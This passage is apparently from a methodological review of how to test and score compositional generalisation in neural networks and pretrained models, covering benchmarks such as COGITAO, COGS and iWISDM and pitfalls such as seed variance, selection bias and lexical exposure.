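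The outputs of one operator also have to be familiar as inputs to the next. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park et al., 2025) studies a task with two random lookup tables. The network must look up a pair of symbols in one table, then the result and a third symbol in the other. Training gives it the final answer but not the intermediate result. If the pairs "a b" and "c d" have given the same answer alongside several third symbols, a learner can guess that they are interchangeable and swap one for the other in new inputs. Chang and colleagues count how many shared third symbols support such a swap.

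With 50 symbols, 5,000 training examples were enough to link every test input to the training data through one shared symbol, but transformers needed more evidence than that. They answered test inputs correctly much earlier in training when more shared symbols linked those inputs to the training data. Accuracy over the whole test set jumped at about 20,000 training examples, a third of the roughly 61,000 possible examples. Accuracy stayed at chance on test inputs that required a table entry never used in training.

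| Task | Growth in data needed when the number of symbols doubles |
|---|---|
| Two lookups, final answer only | 4.8 times |
| Three lookups, final answer only | 6.0 times |
| Three lookups, trained on intermediate results too | 3.4 times |

These rates barely changed between transformers with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger network didn't reduce the data needed.

Networks did far worse when the second symbol of the pair also fed directly into the second table, even after training on nearly every possible input. One reached only 96% after 36,000 passes through the data. When the symbol is reused, two pairs with the same intermediate result are interchangeable only if they also share that symbol, so the network has much less evidence for a common code. Training on intermediate results helped but didn't solve the problem. Graphs in COG and iWISDM often reuse objects this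 way. In the four-picture task, for example, the third object enters two comparisons.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a related bound for language models trained on single skills and then tested on chains of them. A low error rate on each skill doesn't guarantee success on the chain, because the chain can feed a skill inputs that were rare when the model trained on that skill alone. The bound guarantees less as the chain gets longer.

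### Sixty-four contexts, four of them practised

Coverage matters less when the learner already knows what the parts of a task mean. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and networks on the Concrete Permuted Rule Operations task (C-PRO). The task has 12 rules (four logical, four sensory and four motor), and each context combines one rule of each kind, which gives 64 contexts. For example, one context might be to press with the left index finger if both stimuli are red.

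People practised four contexts that together used every rule equally often. Each context combines three rules, so each of the 12 rules occurred exactly once and no two practised contexts shared a rule. Linking all 12 rules through contexts that share rules would take at least six contexts, so no choice of four could by itself determine the correct responses in the other 60.

People still got 84.2% right on new contexts, compared with 87.7% on practised ones and the 25% expected from guessing. They already knew what "both", "red" and "left index finger" mean. Their accuracy was slightly higher on new contexts that shared two rules with a practised one (84.9%) than on those that shared one (83.5%).

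The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units and received the rules and stimuli as codes. Ito and colleagues pretrained some of them on single rules, such as matching each motor rule to its finger, and others on pairs of rules, such as a sensory rule with a motor rule.

| Pretraining | All contexts, before any practice | New contexts, after practising four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 29% |
| Single rules | 32% | 58% |
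| Pairs of rules | 71% | 87% |

Pretraining on single rules doubled the networks' score on new contexts after practice, but pretraining alone left them barely above chance. They had learned the individual rules but not how to combine them. Pretraining on pairs of rules brought them to the human level, but it also covered much of the combining in advance, since each full context added only a third rule. Networks given both kinds of pretraining scored 92% before they had practised on any full context.

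Wide coverage also worked, in that a network without pretraining got 96% right on four contexts after training on the other 60, but it needed up to 4.2 times as many training examples as the network with both kinds of pretraining. The comparison with humans is limited because adults bring decades of experience to the task, while the networks had only the training the experimenters chose.

### Why scaling works on some suites and fails on others

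Redhardt and colleagues' networks came close to perfect scores on withheld tasks, while networks on COGITAO scored about 0% on withheld pairs and those on gCOG fell to chance on deeper trees. The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Redhardt and colleagues | COGITAO, withheld pairs | gCOG, deeper trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 8 to 32 matrices | 3 transformations | 8 operators |
| How parts combine | By addition | One acts on the result of the other | Conditions choose a branch |
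| What is new at test | The selection | The ordered pair | The depth |
| Score | R², with partial credit | Whole grid correct | Answer correct |

The positive results come from withheld tasks drawn from the same family as the training tasks, so the gCOG failure on deeper trees doesn't conflict with them. The support conditions likewise concern new combinations of parts in familiar slots, and a deeper tree adds slots. On withheld gCOG trees of a familiar size, the best network lost only about ten points, which is much closer to the scaling results.

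COGITAO is the harder case, because its training sets look adequate. The three transformations are connected through "mirror", and at least seven of the nine ordered pairs are in training. That share puts COGITAO in Uselis and colleagues' best stage, but each transformation has at most three partners, counting itself, which is similar to the robots with the small vocabulary. Training on a million examples didn't help, as one would expect if there are too few tasks. COG, which has 43 training tasks, also fits this explanation.

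How the parts combine may matter as much. Weight matrices that add up suit a network that tends towards sums, whereas rotating a shifted object requires an intermediate grid that the network has to build for itself. COGITAO's results hint at this, since the grid transformer did much better on withheld combinations when every transformation was a translation, and translations are the transformations whose effects add. Strict scoring of whole grids can't be the main cause of the gap, because accuracy on the cells that matter was also low.

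An experimenter could use COGITAO to test whether models fail because they train on too few transformations or because the transformations are combined in sequence. Models would train on 3, 6, 12 and 24 transformations, with the same share of ordered pairs withheld and the same number of examples per pair each time. If scores on withheld pairs rose with the number of transformations, having too few partners for each transformation would explain the original failure. If those scores stayed near zero while scores on a parallel series of additive tasks rose, the sequential combination would be the more likely cause.

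## Training, tuning and scoring networks

A score on withheld tasks also depends on decisions unrelated to the split, such as when to stop training, which of several runs to report and how to grade the answers. Any of these can change the score by tens of points without making the network better at recombining operators.

### Failures that came from training settings

Researchers who release a dataset usually publish baseline scores with it, often using training settings borrowed from other work. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) retrained transformers with better settings on several such datasets, including PCFG and COGS. PCFG, from Hupkes and colleagues, is a set of string operations such as copying and reversing. In COGS, a network translates sentences like "The puppy slept" into logical formulas.

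| Test | Earlier score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| PCFG, longer sequences | 50% | 85% |
| PCFG, new combinations | 72% | 96% |
| COGS | 35% | 81% |
| SCAN, longer outputs (more than 26 actions) | 0% | 100% |
| CFQ, maximum compound divergence | 19% | 20% |

Much of the gain on COGS came from training for longer. The original experiments used early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on a validation set stops improving. The validation sentences came from the same distribution as the training sentences, so networks soon got nearly all of them right and training stopped while accuracy on new combinations was still rising. When Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in the original code, the score rose from 35% to 65%. With early stopping on, changing the random seed from 1 to 2 lowered the score to 2.5%.

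On PCFG, training for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25 raised the scores to 65% and 87%. The rest of the improvement came from relative position codes and a transformer that reuses the same layer. Three common choices for the relative scale of the word and position codes gave 62%, 78% and 80% on COGS, though all three gave 100% on the ordinary validation set.

A published failure is therefore weak evidence about a network design until someone has varied the training length and the position codes. Some failures persist after such changes. The CFQ scores hardly moved, and Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues found that extra training steps didn't improve generalisation on COGITAO.

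Csordás and colleagues also advise against choosing networks by loss, the quantity that training minimises. On COGS and CFQ, test loss rose during training even as accuracy improved, because the loss on wrong answers grew by more than the loss on right answers shrank.

### Choosing the best run

COGS has no validation set of new combinations, so Csordás and colleagues had to use the test split to find out what helped. Their 81% accuracy is therefore somewhat optimistic, because a score used to choose a network tends to overstate how good the network is.

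Suppose an experimenter trains ten networks, each with a 60% chance of solving any given withheld task, and tests them on 20 such tasks. The best of the ten will solve 15.3 tasks on average, or 76%, because of luck. On fresh tasks, the same network would solve 60% on average.

| Networks trained | Best score on 20 tasks | Best score on 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 76% | 65% |
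| 50 | 83% | 68% |

The inflation depends on how widely the scores spread by chance. With *n* tasks and a success rate of *p*, their standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a network has a 50% chance of solving each task, the standard deviation of its score is 11 points for 20 tasks and 3.5 for 200. The best of ten scores lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 50 about 2.2. Choosing the stopping time, learning rate or network design with the best test score inflates the reported result in the same way. COG's score on withheld tasks is also inflated, because Yang and colleagues took the best of ten networks separately for each task.

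Experimenters can avoid this with a second set of withheld tasks:

1. Divide the withheld tasks into a tuning group and a test group that have no function in common.
2. Choose the design, settings and stopping time by the average score on the tuning group.
3. Train the chosen design again with new seeds, score it once on the test group, and report the average over all the seeds.

In the worked suite, the tuning group could be "same colour And same shape" and "same colour Or different shape", leaving the other two withheld functions for the test. For productivity, Csordás and colleagues suggest making the test harder than the tuning set. With gCOG, an experimenter could train on depths 1 and 3, tune on depth 5 and test on depth 7.

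A tuning set needs enough combinations to be useful. Camposampiero and colleagues compared two ways of choosing networks, by ID accuracy and by accuracy on a single withheld combination. Choosing by ID accuracy did slightly better, but both methods gave scores 9–10 points below those of networks chosen by test score. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) considers an intermediate option, a validation set drawn from the harder end of the training distribution. This leaves every withheld task for testing, but it may not reveal which networks can handle new combinations.

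### How much seeds matter

A seed is a number that determines a network's random starting weights and the order of its training examples. Fifty COG networks with identical settings but different seeds scored 90.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If the scores had followed a bell curve, the best of the 50 would have scored about 97%. The best COG network from any run scored 93.7%, so the spread probably includes a tail of unusually poor runs. Yang and colleagues tried other starting weights, optimisers and training orders, but none reduced the spread without lowering accuracy.

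When scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the average of three seeds has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, and using ten seeds reduces it to 2 points. Two designs whose three-seed averages differ by 4 points may therefore be equally good.

COG's figure comes from familiar tasks, and scores can vary much more on new combinations. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that nearly all the networks in preliminary COGS experiments scored above 99% on the ordinary validation set but from 10% to 70% on the test of new combinations. Ten seeds of a single method ranged from 54% to 73%. The paper recommends comparing methods on the same set of seeds and never choosing a seed by its score.

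A seed that does well on one test set may not do well on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined a different property, whether image networks provably keep their answer when the input changes slightly. For networks trained on handwritten digits, robustness on one test set correlated at 0.97 or more with robustness on another. For networks trained on the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation was as low as 0.31.

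### Counting tasks, not trials

A generator can produce unlimited trials, so experimenters can easily report a score with a tiny margin of error. Suppose an experimenter tests a network on 10,000 trials, 500 from each of 20 withheld tasks, and it gets every trial right on 12 tasks and every trial wrong on the other eight. If the 10,000 trials were independent, its 60% score would have a margin of error of 1 point. But all the trials within each task had the same result, so the experimenter has effectively made only 20 observations, and 12 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate from 36% to 81%.

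Most networks are less all-or-nothing than this. With *m* trials per task, the effective number of independent trials is approximately

$$\frac{\text{total trials}}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. In the example *ρ* is 1, so the 10,000 trials are equivalent to 20 independent trials. Even if *ρ* were only 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 196. The experimenter would learn much more from 2,000 tasks with five trials each.

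COGITAO's tests of withheld pairs use 1,000 test grids per experiment but only five sets of transformations. If the researchers had drawn these sets at random, failure on all five would still be compatible with networks succeeding on up to 45% of sets. The grid transformer scored much better with translations alone, which suggests that some sets are far easier than others.

A network that solves all 300 tasks in a random sample could still fail on many others. Its true failure rate is probably below 1%, because a network that failed on 1% of tasks would solve all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a space of 5.6 billion tasks, 1% is 56 million.

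The bound also applies only to tasks drawn in the same proportions as the sample. In the AutoTask example, only 11% of random draws have an And at both inputs, so a sample of 300 would contain about 33 of them. Success on all 33 would rule out only failure rates above about 9% on such tasks. This is another reason to draw a fixed number of tasks from each level of complexity.

### Exact match and partial credit

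Exact-match scoring counts an answer as right only if every part is right. In a COGITAO grid of 400 cells, a network that gets each cell right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get only 1.8% of grids completely right. At 99.9% per cell, it would get 67%. A small improvement can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Partial credit can make a poor network look good, since most of a grid is empty background. Reporting both scores, with partial credit limited to the cells that the task changes, avoids both mistakes.

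Exact-match scores also fall as tasks get longer, even if a network is equally accurate at every step. A network with 90% accuracy per step would get 81% of two-step tasks right, 73% of three-step tasks and 48% of seven-step tasks. Experimenters should estimate this decline from the shorter tasks and treat only a steeper fall as evidence of a failure of productivity.

### Gaps between ID and OOD scores

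Researchers often measure how badly a network generalises by subtracting its OOD score from its ID score. This gap is misleading when the ID score is low. On COGITAO's test of a withheld pair, the plain transformer has a gap of 16.5 points and the looped transformer a gap of 80.9, but both scored almost nothing on that pair. The plain transformer's gap is smaller only because it learned so little of the training tasks.

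When the test objects were more complex than the training objects, the looped transformer again had the larger gap, 49.3 points against 24.4, although it got more of the new grids right. Experimenters should therefore report both scores and interpret the gap only if the ID score reaches a minimum set in advance, such as 90%.

A fairer summary is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the network achieves on new tasks:

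$$\frac{\text{OOD} - \text{chance}}{\text{ID} - \text{chance}}$$

This also becomes unstable when the ID score is close to chance. "Chance" here should be the score of the best shortcut or blind baseline, not that of a uniform guess over all possible answers.

### Ideal learners as a yardstick

Comparing networks doesn't reveal how much recombination a split requires. *CURI* (Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues, 2021) measured this without using a network. In its benchmark, the learner sees 25 labelled scenes, five of which fit a hidden concept such as "all objects are blue and have the same size", and then decides whether new scenes fit.

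The compositionality gap is the difference between two ideal learners' scores on the test concepts. Each learner weights the concepts available to it by how well they explain the examples. The weak oracle has only the training concepts, while the strong oracle also has the test concepts.

Suppose the hidden task in the clean split of the worked suite is "same colour And same shape", and the learner sees one trial where both features match (answer "yes") and one where neither does ("no"). Of the four training functions, only "same colour Or same shape" fits, so the weak oracle adopts it and gets every trial with exactly one match wrong. The strong oracle also considers the And version, so it has to guess on those trials. If the four kinds of trial are equally common, the weak oracle scores 50% and the strong one 75%, a gap of 25 points. No learner could expect to score higher than the strong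 oracle from these two examples.

The gap in CURI was largest when the test concepts used a colour or shape that no training concept mentioned, and zero when training and test used the same concepts. The best networks usually beat the weak oracle but fell well short of the strong one. They did worse than the weak oracle on concepts with new combinations of number and property, such as "exactly three squares". They also fell short of the strong oracle when the gap was zero, so part of their shortfall was unrelated to composition.

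The gap also depends on the choice of examples. Vedantam and colleagues drew some of the scenes that don't fit a concept from closely related concepts, to make them confusing. When they used random scenes instead, the gap shrank by 5.5 points on average, even though they withheld the same concepts.

The two metrics can give the same network very different scores. Since only 20% of the labelled scenes fit the concept, the first metric averages the accuracy on fitting and non-fitting scenes, so that always answering "no" earns 50% instead of 80%. The second, mean average precision, is high only if the network ranks the fitting scenes above almost all the others in a pool of 44,787. For the best network overall, accuracy fell from 87.9% on familiar concepts to 74.7% on concepts with a new colour, while mean average precision fell from 63.9% to 15.3%.

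The oracles need a complete list of concepts, which is practical for CURI's 14,929 concepts but not for billions of task graphs. In suites that specify the task in an instruction, a program that carries out the most similar training task is a simpler substitute for the weak oracle.

### How much data a network needs

A network that reuses familiar parts should need fewer examples to learn a new combination. *A Benchmark for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (Zerroug, Vaishnav and colleagues, 2022) introduces Compositional Visual Relations (CVR), a benchmark that measures this. Each problem shows four images, and the network has to find the one that breaks a rule, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The 103 rules combine nine basic relations, such as size, position and contact.

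Zerroug and colleagues train networks on 20 to 1,000 examples per rule and summarise the six accuracies in a sample efficiency score:

$$\text{SES} = \frac{\sum_n a_n w_n}{\sum_n w_n}, \qquad w_n = \frac{1}{1 + \ln n}$$

Here *aₙ* is the accuracy after training on *n* examples per rule. Accuracy at 20 examples counts about twice as much as accuracy at 1,000. The other reported measures are the unweighted average accuracy and the number of rules on which accuracy exceeds 80%.

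The weighting can decide which method looks better. These are the results for one design, trained either separately on each rule or on all the rules together:

| Examples per rule | Separate training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31.4% | 26.4% |
| 50 | 37.3% | 28.4% |
| 100 | 37.8% | 31.6% |
| 200 | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| 500 | 42.7% | 51.4% |
| 1,000 | 48.3% | 64.0% |
| Plain average | 39.5 | 40.4 |
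| Sample efficiency score | 38.4 | 37.6 |

With joint training, the network can reuse what the rules have in common. Joint training does worse with few examples and much better with many, so it improves the plain average accuracy but worsens the sample efficiency score. The full set of accuracies is more informative than either score because it shows this difference.

Zerroug and colleagues also tested 21 people on 45 of the rules. With 20 examples per rule, people got 78.7% right. The best network on the same rules had first trained on a million unlabelled CVR images. It got 45.7% right with 20 examples per rule and needed 1,000 to reach 78.3%.

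## Testing pretrained models

Zerroug and colleagues trained their best network on a million CVR images before testing it, and they knew exactly what it had trained on. Experimenters rarely know this about a pretrained model, which has already learned from a huge general collection of text or pictures. T5, an early Google language model, trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the developers of many newer models keep their training data secret.

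An experimenter can generate fresh tasks for a pretrained model but can't tell which combinations of operators are new to it. The suite then measures how well the model carries out tasks built from certain operators. To call the result compositional generalisation, the experimenter has to assume that the model never trained on the withheld combinations, or on others that compute the same function.

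It is safe to assume that a pretrained model has not seen a particular trial before. iWISDM has 64 objects and four locations, so a four-frame trial can take 256⁴ forms, about 4.3 billion, before counting viewing angles. The assumption is much less safe for rules, because web text contains many instructions to do one thing if two items match and another if they don't, and developers could train a model on trials from any public generator.

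Some researchers use the term "compositional generalisation" more loosely. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, fine-tune language models on 4,000 synthetic examples that each combine several skills, and count higher scores on general tests of instruction following as better compositional generalisation. Adding combinations to the training data may well improve a model, but a test of compositional generalisation in the stricter sense withholds some combinations from training.

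*Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) describes testing pretrained models on both a random split and new combinations, as an indirect check on whether they had seen those combinations in pretraining. The models did much better on the random split. If pretraining had taught them the new combinations, the two scores should have been close. The gap suggests that any earlier exposure didn't help much, but it can't rule exposure out.

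### Words the model already knows

Pretraining can undermine a split by exposing the model to combinations withheld from the training set. In COGS, which pairs sentences with logical formulas, "hedgehog" appears in one training sentence, as part of the subject, and in the test sentences as part of the object. A pretrained model may have already seen the word used in objects. Orhan (2021) found in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* that pretrained models generalised better on COGS and SCAN than models trained from scratch. T5 scored about 83% on the COGS test.

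Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, objected that T5's pretraining data almost certainly contained "hedgehog" as a grammatical object. They compared this to asking about slugs in the wug test, in which a child who has never heard the word "wug" has to say what two of them are called. The child could answer the question about slugs by remembering the word "slugs".

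Kim and colleagues tried two ways of replacing the controlled words with ones T5 hadn't seen in pretraining. One uses invented strings such as "bahufowu", after a search to confirm that they don't occur in T5's training text. The other adds to the model's vocabulary new entries that didn't exist during pretraining. They trained T5 on each version of COGS with five seeds. They also wrote 12,000 test sentences that keep the controlled words in the positions they had in training, to measure how hard the words are in themselves.

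| Controlled words | Familiar position | New position | Whole COGS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 97% | 96% | 83% |
| Invented strings (four kinds) | 70–78% | 74–80% | 64–69% |
| New vocabulary entries, random starting values | 79% | 37% | 32% |
| New vocabulary entries, average starting values | 38% | 7% | 6% |

The whole test scores lower than the new-position column because it also contains new sentence structures.

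Kim and colleagues conclude that exposure had inflated the published score by 14–19 points, judging by the strings, or about 51 points, judging by the new entries. The strings are weaker evidence about recombination than this suggests, because accuracy fell by about as much in familiar positions as in new ones. T5 found the strings harder wherever they appeared, and moving them to a new position caused no extra drop. The new entries did expose a failure to recombine. With random starting values, T5 got 79% right in familiar positions and 37% in new ones. It wasn't simply unable to produce the new entries, since about 97% of its answers on the new-position sentences contained at least one.

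*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) repeated the word replacement and found that pretrained models got much worse while models trained from scratch did not, since a real word like "hedgehog" is as arbitrary to them as an invented one like "bahufowu".

Kim and colleagues also report that more pretraining made the problem worse, but the evidence for a steady trend is thin. They gave a smaller T5 different amounts of pretraining text and then trained it on COGS with new vocabulary entries. It scored 75% on the whole test with no pretraining, 52% after 50 million tokens, 79% after 100 million, and 28% when fully pretrained. The overall correlation was weak (−0.29, p = 0.07). Full pretraining did a lot of harm in this setup, though the fully pretrained model had also trained on different text from the others.

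Leaked words can't easily explain all the benefit of pretraining either. Orhan found that models pretrained only on non-English text, or only on computer code, also generalised better on SCAN and COGS, although such text contains far fewer English sentences that use the benchmarks' words. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made generalisation worse.

Although T5 never saw the logical formulas for the withheld sentences, Kim and colleagues argue that the split tests whether a model can adapt to a new task when some words are missing from the examples. The original question was whether someone who understands "X saw Y" thereby understands "Y saw X", and this can't be tested on a learner that has already seen both.

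The choice of remedy depends partly on access to the model. Adding vocabulary entries requires the model's weights, so a model available only through a company's interface has to be tested with invented strings. If the training text is secret, the experimenter can't search it for an invented string, but a longer string is very unlikely to occur there by chance. There are about 8 billion strings of seven letters, few enough for some to turn up in a very large corpus, and about 1.7 × 10²¹ strings of fifteen. T5 scored about the same with long strings as with short ones.

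### iWISDM in early 2024

Between 24 January and 5 April 2024, Lei and colleagues tested three commercial pretrained models (GPT-4V, Gemini-Pro-1.0 and Claude-3) and two open ones (InternLM-XComposer2 and MMICL) on iWISDM. They excluded other open models that couldn't take ten images in a row. The trials came from the three levels of complexity that they had defined with AutoTask, with 6, 8 and 9 frames respectively. Six people answered 150 trials drawn from the same levels.

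People got 78–98% right, depending on the level. GPT-4V was generally the best model and MMICL the worst, but the models differed much less from each other than from people. The gap between models and people was measured on models from early 2024, and two features of the design make it hard to interpret even for those models.

First, Lei and colleagues limited every answer to between five and eight tokens and told the models to reply only with one of the listed options. A typical medium-level question asks whether objects 7 and 2, or objects 8 and 4, share a location. If so, the model must compare objects 3 and 1, and otherwise objects 6 and 5. The models had no room to write down any of these comparisons. Pruthi and colleagues' small transformers scored 0% on letter tables without training on intermediate results and almost perfectly with it, so a ban on written reasoning could account for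 much of a model's failure. The people tested had no such limit on their thinking.

The other is that the complexity levels didn't rank the tasks by difficulty for most models. Accuracy fell clearly with complexity only for GPT-4V and Gemini-Pro-1.0. Further tests on some of the models gave a similarly mixed picture:

- Extra blank frames between objects had little effect, as one would expect of models that receive all the frames at once.
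- In the two open models, accuracy fell as tasks contained more And, Or and comparison operators.
- More objects lowered the open models' accuracy at the low level but raised it at the medium and high levels.
- The open models did much worse on high-level tasks that asked for a location or category than on yes-or-no tasks. Part of this drop comes from guessing, which earns 50% with two options, 25% with four locations and 12.5% with eight categories.

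The prompt that Lei and colleagues print for the high level also contains mistakes. In one worked example, the question is whether object 1 is somewhere other than the bottom left, and the answer given is "bottom right". In another, the question is whether two objects belong to the same category, and the answer given is "lighting". Both answers should be yes or no. The question the model has to solve refers to an object 4 that the instruction never introduces. If the models received the prompt as printed, some of their errors at this level were the experimenters' fault.

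Lei and colleagues argue that the models' failures didn't come from poor recognition, because the models did well on category questions about a single frame. That evidence doesn't cover locations. Tasks that involved only locations were the hardest for almost all the models at almost every level, and Lei and colleagues themselves point to weak spatial recognition.

### COGITAO with five examples

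Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues tested newer models on COGITAO, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Since they couldn't know what these models had trained on, they defined the split within each prompt. Each prompt contained five worked examples and a new grid to transform, and a combination counted as new if it was missing from the examples. They used the same five sets of transformations as in their main experiments, with ten prompts for each, and sent each prompt once.

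In one version, the task code used real names, such as "translate_up" and "rotate90". In the other it used arbitrary codes, such as "t1" and "t2", so the model had to work out from the examples what each code did. These are the numbers of grids that the two best models got completely right, out of 50 (or 49 where marked with an asterisk):

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro, names | Gemini 3 Pro, codes | o3, names | o3, codes |
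|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pair, examples of single steps and pairs | 39 | 28 | 19 | 13 |
| Familiar pair, examples of pairs only | 35 | 27 | 18 | 20 |
| New pair, examples of single steps and pairs | 14 | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| New pair, examples of pairs only | 11 | 4* | 0 | 1 |
| Three steps, examples of one and two | 24 | 15 | 6 | 13 |
| One step, larger grid | 34 | 36* | 19 | 24 |
| One step, more objects | 33 | 39 | 13 | 15 |

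None of the other three models got more than two grids right on any of the tests with new combinations. One of them, GPT-4.1 mini, has no built-in reasoning phase, but it is also small, so we can't tell from its scores how much written reasoning helps.

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues see the drop on new combinations as the same failure they found in small networks. Accuracy did drop, but Gemini 3 Pro still got 28% of new pairs right with names and 36% with codes after five examples, while the small networks scored at most 0.1% after 100,000 examples. Three-step tasks were often easier than new pairs, as they were for the small networks.

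Some of Gemini 3 Pro's errors have nothing to do with recombination. It failed on 22–34% of the one-step tasks, which required applying a single transformation to a larger or more crowded grid. Five examples may also be too few to determine what every code does, particularly when all of them show pairs, so a wrong answer may reflect a reasonable guess about an unclear rule.

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues write that all but one of the models did significantly better with real names, but their counts don't support this. Over all seven tests, Gemini 3 Pro got 190 grids right with names and 167 with codes, while o3 got 79 with names and 94 with codes. The names don't fully specify the transformations, because "rotate90" doesn't give the direction and "translate_up" doesn't give the distance. Small differences in the table mean little, since each score comes from about 50 prompts that cover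 only five sets of transformations.

Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the older models' scores are probably lower than what the leading models of late 2026 would achieve on the same prompts.

### Easy questions, every time

The newest models rarely fail on simple tasks when they get one try at each. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how often they are right every time, by running 18 models repeatedly on 544 text and picture questions. Most people can answer these questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with a seed question and three close variants.

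The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored the 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between being right at least once and being right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

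Part of that gap arises because small error rates compound, as they do in longer tasks. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. An experimenter should therefore compare a consistency score with the score that independent errors would give. If the measured score is well above that, the errors cluster in a few tasks, which are worth studying one by one.

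Kelly and colleagues also filtered the questions, keeping a seed question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The scores therefore show how models do on easy questions that at least one recent predecessor got wrong, not on a random sample of easy questions.

Each of these questions tests one basic skill, not composition. They matter for task suites because 73% of the remaining wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did on text and symbols. If a model fails on a suite that uses pictures, perception is the first cause to rule out, even for the best models.

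### Running a suite on a pretrained model

An experimenter can recover some of the lost control by treating the prompt as the training set, as the COGITAO test does, and giving the operators invented names that the model can't already know. In the worked suite, "same colour" might become "bahufowu" and "different shape" might become "tayutenotipevobe". The prompt would show each operator on its own and in some combinations, and the test would use the withheld combinations. The examples must leave only one possible meaning for each name, which the experimenter can check by listing the possible rules and crossing out those that don't fit.

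To find out why a model fails, the experimenter can present the same trials in several versions:

| Stimuli | Operator names | What a lower score than in the first row suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Text, such as "red circle, red square" | Ordinary | (baseline) |
| Pictures | Ordinary | Trouble reading the pictures |
| Text | Invented, with definitions | Reliance on familiar names |
| Text | Invented, with examples only | Reliance on familiar names, or trouble working out the rule |

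Invented names should also be tested in familiar combinations, a further check from Kim and colleagues. If scores fall equally on familiar and new combinations, the names themselves are hard for the model to handle, and the result provides little evidence about recombination.

Each operator also needs a test by itself, because scores on single operators predict what a model that combines them perfectly would achieve. Suppose a model gets each single test in the worked suite right 90% of the time, and its errors on the two tests are independent. On "same colour And same shape", it would then do as follows:

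| Trial | Correct answer | Share of trials | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | Yes | 1/2 | 81% |
| Only colour matches | No | 1/6 | 91% |
| Only shape matches | No | 1/6 | 91% |
| Neither matches | No | 1/6 | 99% |

The average is 87%, so a model that scores 65% is losing most of its accuracy when it combines the tests. A model that ignores shape scores 83% on this mix, close to 87%, so the experimenter should check each kind of trial separately.

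The experimenter should generate the test trials with a new, private random seed, since a published test set may end up in the next model's training data. A new seed changes the pictures but not the rules. To change the rules too, the experimenter can draw new task graphs, add an unpublished operator, and run the audit for repeated functions on the new tasks. The audit can compare the test tasks with the examples in the prompt, but not with the model's earlier training. This limit matters because Llama-3-8B predicted programs' outputs better when its fine-tuning data included other solutions to the same problems.

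Comparisons between models and people should give both the same instructions, worked examples and answer options. Lei and colleagues came close to this, since their participants saw the images next to the task's text after a general description. The time to think should also match, so the experimenter can let the model write out its reasoning or limit how long people have to answer.

It's worth running the suite with immediate answers, with written reasoning, and with permission to write and run code, because each condition measures something different. An immediate answer requires the model to carry out all the operators internally. Written reasoning lets it store each result, so the remaining errors are more likely to come from misreading the rule or getting a single step wrong. With code, the computer carries out the operators, so a chain of seven steps is hardly harder than a chain of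 two, and the score depends mostly on whether the model understood the instruction and read the stimulus correctly.

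## What a result can and cannot show

A score on withheld tasks applies to one trained network, one generator and one split. Researchers usually want to conclude something broader: that the network composes, that its design can't compose, that the network will fail on real tasks, or that it has a general ability.

### "It passed, so it composes"

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument concerned how the mind represents thoughts, but most of the tests it inspired measure only answers. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. A network has behavioural systematicity if it answers correctly on new combinations. It has representational systematicity if its internal states consist of reusable parts that it recombines. A network that relies on a shortcut can look systematic in its behaviour without such states.

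Animal research shows how a test result can be misread. In one test, an animal sees a pair of matching shapes and has to choose another matching pair over a mismatched one. Researchers once took success as evidence that the animal understood "same" and "different". Later experiments found that some animals were responding to how much variety a set contained. With only two items, judging by sameness and judging by variety lead to the same choice, so researchers can't tell from the score which rule an animal used.

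Vegner and colleagues also describe a transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn extremely well, yet the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible roads. When researchers forced it to take detours, far fewer of its routes were valid.

How much a pass shows also depends on how new the test combinations were. Vegner and colleagues use three levels that Hadley proposed in 1994 for language learners. They doubt that the levels carry over to pictures, but a task code or instruction has positions just as a sentence does, so the levels can be applied to task suites:

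| Level | What the learner can handle | A test that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | New combinations, with every part in a position it had in training | COGITAO's withheld pairs |
| Quasi | One familiar structure nested inside another | gCOG's trees of depth 5 and 7 |
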